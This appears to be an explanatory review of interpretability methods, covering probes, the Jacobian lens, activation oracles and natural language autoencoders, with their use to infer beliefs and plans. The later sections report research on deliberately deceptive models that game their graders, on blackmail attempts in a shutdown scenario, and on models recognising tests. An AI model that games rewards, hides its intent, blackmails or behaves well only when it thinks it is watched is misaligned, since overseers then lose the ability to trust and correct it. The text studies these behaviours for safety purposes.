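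The probe results count against this for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. At 99.6% accuracy per square, a probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards, so the network's internal state contains nearly the whole board. Some squares don't affect the legal moves in a given position, but they will in other positions, and Harding's second condition doesn't require a network to use a property on every input. Still, the 2025 paper measured whether a model would rely on the full board in a new task, and being able to read the board with a probe doesn't show that it would.

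The network's use of the board also varies during a game. From about move 30, the network increasingly often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. It can't have worked out those moves from a board it had not yet finished computing. Yet edits to the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits, some of which find legal moves without the full board. When few empty squares are left, a simpler rule may often be enough.

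The Othello experiments meet the third condition only in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's looser form, because the researchers inserted the false boards themselves. Harding's version requires mistakes that the network makes on its own. These are rare in the main network, but Li and colleagues also trained another on championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. If correcting a misread square made those predictions legal, that would be good evidence that the network had misrepresented the board.

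### How features get their labels

In Othello, researchers know the true board and can try out different labels for it. They have no list of candidate properties for a feature in a large language model, so they usually run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages that activate the feature most, and describe what those passages have in common.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in 2023. One language model writes a description from the top examples. A second model uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on each word of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Tigges and colleagues' tests of neuron descriptions are broadly similar.

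The following invented example applies this scoring to the unit for dogs and foxes.

| Passage about | Real activation | Predicted from "dogs" | Predicted from "dogs and foxes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A puppy | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| A fox | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| A cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with real activation | | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The broader label has the higher correlation, so we have to choose it if correlation is the only test. If we leave out the fox, both labels score 0.99 and the test doesn't distinguish them. Looking only at the top examples has a similar weakness, because the fox, with an activation of 6, might not be among them.

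Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a case of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences that most activated a neuron often had an obvious theme, but the theme changed when the sentences came from a different dataset. They attribute this partly to the fact that each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Since the neuron was the same, it probably responded to something more complicated that each dataset showed only in part. They recommend checking a neuron's label on several datasets.

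A label based on top examples also describes only what activates a feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels predict what happens when a researcher amplifies the feature. They often didn't, as with the neuron that adds the word "John" in two unrelated contexts. Descriptions based on the words a feature promotes did better on this test, and combining both kinds of description worked best overall. These results fit the idea that meaning depends on both information and use.

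Chalmers mentions a real counterpart to the foxes, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. This feature can also be active on other bridges, so based on its inputs it might mean something like "famous bridge". But amplifying it had an effect specific to the Golden Gate Bridge, which favours the narrower label. Chalmers also questions the use of Claude itself to judge what the features' examples had in common.

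Some labels name something the model doesn't represent at all. One feature that is active when the model flatters the user is labelled "sycophancy". But people can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, so the feature may reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a concept the model uses.

### From concepts to propositions

Even a correct label for a feature usually gives only a concept. Chalmers points out that if the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Someone who knew the whole proposition might still not know whether the model treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition made for the sake of argument. Philosophers call these attitudes to a proposition, which include belief and desire, propositional attitudes.

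Chalmers therefore proposes *propositional interpretability*, which aims to identify these attitudes, and challenges researchers to build a "thought log" that lists them as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Although nobody has such complete information about a person, researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a network.

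Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Probes can detect propositions, such as whether there is a black disc on e4, but each probe needs its own training data with known answers. Probes mostly detect something like belief, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, but they mainly find concepts, and no dictionary could have an item for every proposition. A model's written reasoning comes in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of what the model is doing internally.

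One approach is to build propositions out of concepts. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who used one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third probe detected which name the model had bound to which country, giving propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The Othello board has a similar structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) observes that squares and colours are distinct concepts, whereas separate linear probes treat each combination of the two as unrelated to the others.

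Chalmers answers several objections to the project:

- **Networks may not have minds.** Chalmers proposes a broader category of attitudes that doesn't require one. In this sense even a thermostat represents the current temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70.
- **The list would never end.** Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A log could include only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones.
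- **Meaning depends on the outside world.** On a planet where another liquid looks and behaves just like water, the word "water" would refer to that liquid, even if the speakers' internal states were the same as ours. Researchers could include facts about the environment, or use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".
- **Attitudes leave out the mechanism.** Two networks might both represent "p or q" but compute it differently, and so behave differently in a new situation. Chalmers suggests also logging the mechanism behind each attitude where possible.

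*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a harder objection by arguing that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit all the evidence about a system equally well, in which case a thought log would partly record the interpreter's choices. For example, a chess program that moves its queen to f8 might want to win and judge that the move wins, or want to lose and judge that the move loses. The paper concludes that we must either find strict constraints that single out one interpretation or give up the view that attitudes are whatever best makes sense of a system.

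Evidence from inside the network could supply some of these constraints. If the same internal state also led the program to predict a win for White when analysing someone else's game, it would be more plausible to read that state as a judgment about who is winning, whatever the program's own goal. Such evidence couldn't distinguish between two sets of attitudes that matched on every internal state and every intervention, as accounts A and C did for the three-neuron network.

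## Translating internal states into words

Chalmers's thought log would consist of sentences, but probes and circuits give researchers labels and diagrams. Other tools turn an activation directly into words. The simplest return a ranked list of single words, and the most expressive return a paragraph of English.

### Using the output layer early

To predict the next token, a transformer multiplies the last layer's residual vector by a fixed matrix, W_U, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies the same step to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers.

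The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same directions for the same words. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, which the output layer reads as "cat" and "dog", and a late layer swaps them. A middle-layer vector of (0, 3) then leads the model to output "cat", but the logit lens gives "dog".

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) called the logit lens useful but often brittle. They trained a correction for each layer so that its reading would match the model's final output as closely as possible. This *tuned lens* predicts the output better than the logit lens, but it tends to show the final answer when researchers want to see the steps before it.

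### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured the correction instead of training it. A small change to the vector at layer ℓ changes the final-layer vector at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of slopes that gives the size of each of these changes. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses an average:

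J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. The reading is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual normalisation and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged. In the example above, J_ℓ would swap the two entries, and the lens would correctly give "cat".

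The averaging separates what a state represents from how the model happens to be using it. In this invented example, the numbers measure how strongly a state that represents France pushes the model towards each of three words.

| Context | "France" | "Paris" | "wine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about capitals | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A question about drinks | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A question about someone's home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
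| Average | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A Jacobian from the first context alone would rank "Paris" highest. The average ranks "France" highest, because the state promotes that word everywhere.

The lens can show steps that never appear in the output. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copying, the readings included "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens gave "Soccer". When they exchanged the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction for an equal one along "Rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby. The model therefore uses this direction. (They also use the lens to argue that language models have a shared internal workspace.)

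The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gets around this by deriving a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and ranking the candidates against the activation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found that J-lens readings mostly concern what the model will output soon. Like attribution patching, the lens is also limited by its reliance on slopes, which describe only small changes.

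In roughly the first third of a model's layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. The R-lens, a later variant, calculates the slopes differently so that fewer errors build up on the way back from the last layer. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not until layer 14. At least some of the early noise therefore came from the J-lens method rather than from a lack of readable content in those layers.

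Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further version, the J++ lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. It also includes the R-lens's change. The lens still uses one matrix per layer, and in their tests it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor.

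The advantage may depend on model size. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested. In one test on GPT-2, the plain logit lens ranked the correct token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers, though that J-lens was averaged over at most 150 texts.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. Unlike a probe, it needs no new training for each property. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles for four models, using about a million examples with known answers. Training the one for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end processor. In one test, the model under study had a secret word it would not reveal. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers gave the oracle activations from the point where the model's reply begins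 and asked, "What is the secret word?" The oracles had learned only from the original models, but they could also answer questions about versions that had been trained further.

An oracle's correct answer may still come from the surrounding text. In about 600,000 of its training examples, the oracle had to produce words from just before or after the activation, so it may have learned to reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this *text inversion*. On three tasks where text inversion cannot help, oracles did no better than chance or barely better. In one task, a model worked on problems with or without a key piece of information. The researchers gave the oracle activations from phrases that were identical in both cases, such as "No, because it's a". The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53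 of 54 cases.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, including better training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions at once. A different problem is that a question can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian could guess from the question alone.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a way to explain activations without asking questions about them. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) converts an activation into a code and back, but the code is ordinary English.

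An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's starting vector. It writes a description of four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the description, but not the activation or the original text, and a learned linear map turns its final state into an estimate of the activation.

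For an activation h, a description z and the reconstructor's guess R(z), training minimises the average of

|h − R(z)|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its output closer to the activation h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead, because it produces discrete words and gradients can't pass through them. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of the reconstruction error. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its style at the start of this stage.

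The training objective doesn't require readable English. When the researchers began with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction kept improving. They therefore gave both halves a *warm start*. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text, asked what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one, and trained both halves on the answers. These answers were guesses, because Claude never saw the activations.

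To report the quality of the reconstructions, the researchers use the share of variance explained:

1 − (the NLA's error) / (the error from always guessing the average activation)

A value of 0 means the description was no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The warm start alone typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, raising the value from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

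NLA descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the reply began, and in one case before the prompt contained anything Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. It is hard to think of a question they could have asked an oracle that would have led them to this mismatch.

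### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

The researchers edited a description to test whether it captured something the model uses. They asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

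The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Then they added a multiple of Δ to the model's real activation at the line break. With a large enough multiple, "rabbit" disappeared, and about half the time the model completed the rhyme with the new theme, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were odd or incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

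Steering towards a description that contains "mouse" might just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment reduces this worry. A system prompt showed Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of that part of the prompt and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often, though the edit had not introduced the word "odd". The effect was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup on the public version of the model.

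Both experiments show that some words in a description correspond to states that affect the output, but they don't show that the rest of the description is true. For example, the description that mentioned the rabbit also quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split descriptions into separate claims and compare each claim with the text Opus 4.6 had been reading.

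| What the claim concerns | Share correct |
|---|---|
| A theme of the text | 64% |
| A named person, place or thing | 28% |
| A specific detail | 24% |

Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check, and nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model was thinking.

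In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. But a second model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An NLA description can therefore be very informative even if most of its claims are wrong. The count of unsupported claims is strict, because it includes any claim that the text doesn't settle, and some of those could be true of the model's internal state.

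Neither group found that the descriptions became more truthful as training improved reconstruction, but their results differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Lek and colleagues, who trained NLAs for three smaller models, found that an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose as reconstruction improved.

### An autoencoder that starts with falsehoods

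The warm start relies on Claude's guesses, so one study tested what happens when the guesses are bad. The researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and varied only the guesses. In one version, every guess ended with the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within 100 steps, probably because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that is always the same carries no information about the activation.

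In another version, Claude had to make every statement false but still related to the text. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
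| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim is "plausible" if a judge model rates it as true of the text. The NLA that started with falsehoods eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The ordinary NLA's claims also became less truthful as its reconstructions improved.

One reason may be that the false descriptions were partly true. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make things up. Much of the reconstruction depends on that word, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last word, still reached 0.67. The false claims may also have been wrong in consistent ways that the reconstructor could learn to decode.

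The study used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's setup. NLAs for larger models may do better. The one for Opus 4.6 was right much more often, although it explained less of the variance (0.61). This also suggests that variance explained is a poor guide to which NLA to trust.

### Why reconstruction doesn't guarantee truth

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying a state from characterising it. Suppose a description reads "this state is active on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, the reconstruction error would be the same even if the second half were false or missing.

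Suppose again that x and y in the three-neuron network come from two smoke detectors, and that a verbaliser writes "the building is on fire" whenever the activations are (2, 1, 1). If the reconstructor has learned to return (2, 1, 1) for that sentence, it reconstructs the activations perfectly even when steam from a shower set off the detectors and there is no fire.

The objective also rewards descriptions of things that the network doesn't use. When exactly one input is on, h1 and h2 are always 1 and 0, but the idle neuron h3 may be 0 or 1. If the description omits h3, the reconstructor's best guess is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. The verbaliser can avoid this error by reporting h3.

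Conversely, the verbaliser receives no reward for some true descriptions. Lek and colleagues give the example of four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the other two point in opposite directions. The reconstructor's expected squared error is therefore 2 for any guess of length 1, the same as with no description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. Knowing that the activation is horizontal helps it remove the noise, so the verbaliser is rewarded for saying so. In three models, this reduced the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support from 78–84% to 61–73%.

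*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much individual claims in a description affect the reconstruction. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse, though the true share is probably higher because the test misses some real effects. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the reconstructions largely intact, but masking the content words made them much worse, which suggests that they depend on the gist.

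Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial data with known contents. In all five standard runs, the two halves developed private codes made up of false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A second reconstructor, trained separately, mostly could not use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs, because translating descriptions into French or shuffling their paragraphs did little harm to the reconstructions. Those tests would expose a code that depends on exact wording or order, but they might not expose one in which a false statement stands for something else, because the false statement survives translation.

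An NLA can also miss details even when it explains much of the variance across a wide range of texts. In a test of three open-weight NLAs, researchers varied only the price of a can of soup in a school maths problem. For all three, always guessing the average activation across the variants would have given a smaller error than the NLA's reconstructions. The descriptions might reveal that the model was working on a shopping problem, but they were not reliable about the calculation.

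### How to read the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers of NLA descriptions to trust themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check what they can against the text. They treat the rest as hypotheses to test by other means. In one case, a deliberately faulty calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. The researchers then traced the computation with an attribution graph, which showed the same thing.

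This advice is sound, but a recurring theme may still not explain the model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions helped an AI agent predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with NLAs, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour it affected, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

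A describer is also a language model with knowledge of its own. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that a describer could pass common tests of such methods without access to the other model's internals, and that its descriptions often reflected this knowledge. In one experiment, researchers used an oracle built from Qwen3-32B to look for facts about Chinese politics that Qwen3-32B itself avoids discussing. The oracle supplied some of these facts, but on some prompts it revealed more when the researchers gave it no activation.

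As with probes, researchers can check for this by comparing the result with that of a model given only the text. Some descriptions pass this check. When researchers steered Qwen3-32B slightly towards talking like a pirate, its writing hardly changed. A model given only the writing did not detect the steering, but the oracle detected it from the activations.

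## Inferring beliefs, plans and other states of the whole model

A description such as "the model suspects that this is a test" attributes a state to the whole model, although the evidence comes from particular activations. The step from one to the other is an argument with three premises:

1. An internal state varies with the situation as the belief would.
2. Changing the state changes the model's behaviour as gaining or losing the belief would.
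3. The state combines with the model's other states, so its effect depends on what else the model represents and what it is trying to do.

These premises can make belief the best explanation, though they don't prove that the model has the belief. Suppose again that x and y in the three-neuron network come from two smoke detectors. h2 meets the first two premises, because it is 1 when both detectors are on and changing it changes the fault light. But it always affects the light in the same way, so calling it a belief explains nothing that the arithmetic doesn't already explain. The third premise is more plausible for Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiment where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often, probably because it combined the idea that even numbers earn a penalty with a tendency to avoid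 penalties.

### Four criteria for a belief

Decision theorists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices. One method is to pay for forecasts. Someone who announces a probability x for an event receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Forecasters can expect to earn the most by announcing the probability they believe. For example, someone who thinks the event 70% likely can expect 79 cents from announcing 70%, but only 70 cents from announcing 100%. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that this doesn't work for a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. The paper proposes looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and it gives four criteria for judging candidates.

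| Criterion | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match the truth on questions that the model should be able to answer |
| Coherence | Fit together across related sentences: if "Paris is in France" gets 90%, its negation should get about 10% |
| Uniformity | Be readable in the same way for every subject, from cities to numbers |
| Use | Help determine what the model outputs |

A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy is a criterion because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model succeeds. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but that is much harder to test. Use corresponds to the second premise. Coherence and uniformity support the third, since a state that means the same thing everywhere is easier for other parts of the model to combine with their own information.

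Not all of the criteria suit every kind of state. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to representations of emotions in language models. The evidence is strongest for use, because interventions on these representations change how often models cheat on tasks, attempt blackmail or flatter users. Coherence has partial support, and uniformity is not yet established. Accuracy has no direct counterpart, since an emotion isn't true or false.

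### Truth and common opinion

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, with high accuracy on their own data, which contained no negations. A probe that detected truth would label a statement and its negation differently. But when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

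In 2022, Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels by rewarding it for coherent answers, but it also failed when the wording of negations changed. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence alone isn't enough to identify belief, because many other properties, such as "true in a certain imaginary world", obey the same logic as "true".

They also object that a probe may track what most people believe. The following examples show why accuracy seldom rules this out.

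| Statement | True | Widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins can fly | No | No |
| Goldfish forget everything within seconds | No | Yes |

Only the goldfish example distinguishes truth from common opinion. Such examples are uncommon because researchers need statements with settled answers, and truth and common opinion agree on most of those. Even the goldfish example doesn't distinguish what is true from what the model takes to be true, because the model may share the misconception. An intervention would be more informative. Suppose we push the state towards "false" for some widely accepted fact. If the model then denies the fact but still reports that most people accept it, the state is a better candidate for a belief than for a record of common opinion.

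*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results about coherence. It tested factual statements that were true, false or neither. The probabilities read from the models were rarely exactly coherent, but they usually needed only modest adjustments to become so. For example, if a statement gets 0.80 and its negation gets 0.30, lowering each by 0.05 makes them add up to 1. The statements came from controlled factual domains, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversation. The objection about common opinion also still applies, because common opinion may be nearly as coherent as truth.

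Behaviour has also become better evidence of what a model believes. A model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it that pays two to one seems not to have a stable belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that such conflicts are much less common in the most capable models. Weaker models sometimes seem to answer from a single underlying estimate but convert it into numbers inconsistently.

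The same paper discusses whether a belief belongs to the trained network, to one run of it on a particular prompt, or to a character that the network is playing. A model's beliefs change as it deliberates, which is a reason to attribute some of them to a single run. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to read the model's state at that point. The lens gave "unsafe" and "dangerous" for a Claude model, but "pain" and "feels" for the same model before its training as an assistant. The alarm therefore seems to belong to the assistant character that this training produced.

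### Signs of deception

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for deception in a model that other researchers had deliberately made untrustworthy by training it first on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then on tasks where it learned to cheat. For 40 ordinary coding requests, Gurnee's team counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten at the start of the reply. These words appeared often in the untrustworthy model and almost never in a normal one.

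The words were already common after the model had read the documents but before it had practised cheating. They may therefore partly reflect what it had read, so we can't treat them as a direct measure of intent to deceive. In a second model, trained to exploit flaws in its own grading system and hide this, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in the comparison model. The researchers knew what each model was hiding when they chose the words to count. An auditor of a new model would not know this.

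### Plans

A state that represents a plan should affect the steps that lead to its goal. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the next line the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The intervention changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, as we would expect of a plan, whereas a simple tendency to say "light" wouldn't explain "morning".

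A list of words can't show whether a model has adopted a plan or only considered it. The researchers gave the same model a well-known test in which an email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "solution", but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

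### Whether a model thinks it is being tested

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail scenario. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Researchers know which prompts are tests but can't directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*), so they check whether a measure of this belief changes in the expected ways.

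Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to replies by Claude Opus 4.6. They took descriptions from 50 random points in each reply and counted the reply as showing awareness of being tested if any description referred to a test. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test.

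These percentages don't measure how confident the model is. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others, about 5% of replies would count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, and even descriptions taken right next to an explicit statement of suspicion did not mention the suspicion.

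The researchers then made the prompts for 11 evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, though several changes were small enough to be noise. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler score, based on how strongly the J-lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. This score fell on all 11 evaluations, and the fall was statistically significant on eight. But on 6 of 16 evaluations, the score was no higher than in ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

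A tool that only recognised the format of exam questions could pass both of these checks, as Devbunova's work on probes suggests. Both groups also steered the model along a direction computed from prompts that announced a test and matched prompts that didn't. Their measures rose and fell as expected, but this mainly shows that the tools can detect a direction that the researchers added.

Suppressing the state is a better test because it shows whether the model uses that state. Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the blackmail test.

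| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Removing an unused record of the prompt's format would not have this effect. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused to blackmail anyone, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. The researchers compared the altered model with an unaltered one but didn't report the effect of removing the same number of unrelated directions, so general damage may explain some of the 13 blackmail attempts.

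### The user who was "really" Russian

Untranslated answers in the training data led early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer some English prompts in Russian or another language, but it is less clear what the model believed about the users. In one case the user's message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the NLA descriptions hardly ever mentioned any foreign language other than the one the model switched to.

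The researchers concluded that the model suspected the user was a native speaker of the other language. The training data support the slightly weaker conclusion that the model guessed the original language of the prompt. That guess was enough to predict the untranslated answers, and it didn't require any view about the user. If the model did have such a view, it should also use it elsewhere, for instance when guessing where the user lives. Nobody has reported testing this, so the third premise is unsupported here.

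It is also unclear when the state appeared. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka". When Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator J-lens readings from the same layer, it found nothing specific to Russian before that word. The lens may have missed a state that the NLA detected, or the NLA may have added a detail that was not there.

### The claim of a global workspace

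Gurnee and colleagues also argue that language models have developed something similar to the "global workspace" that the psychologist Bernard Baars described in 1988. Baars proposed that the brain consists of many specialised processes that work in parallel, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues call the language model's equivalent the J-space. It contains the vectors formed by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25.

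They tested for five properties that people associate with conscious access.

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report it | Replace an item that the model has silently chosen, such as a sport | The new item reached the top five answers in 59% of trials using only the J-space part of its vector, and in 5% using the rest |
| The model can control it | Ask the model to imagine that a text has some property, such as being Python code | The property's name rose by several standard deviations in the J-space; a probe outside the J-space barely moved |
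| It carries reasoning | Change "spider" to "ant" while the model works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has | The answer changed from 8 to 6; similar swaps worked in 70% of trials |
| Many processes can use it | Make the same swap, such as France for China, under different questions | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Routine processing bypasses it | Change "Spanish" to "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | The model called the language French but continued the passage in Spanish |

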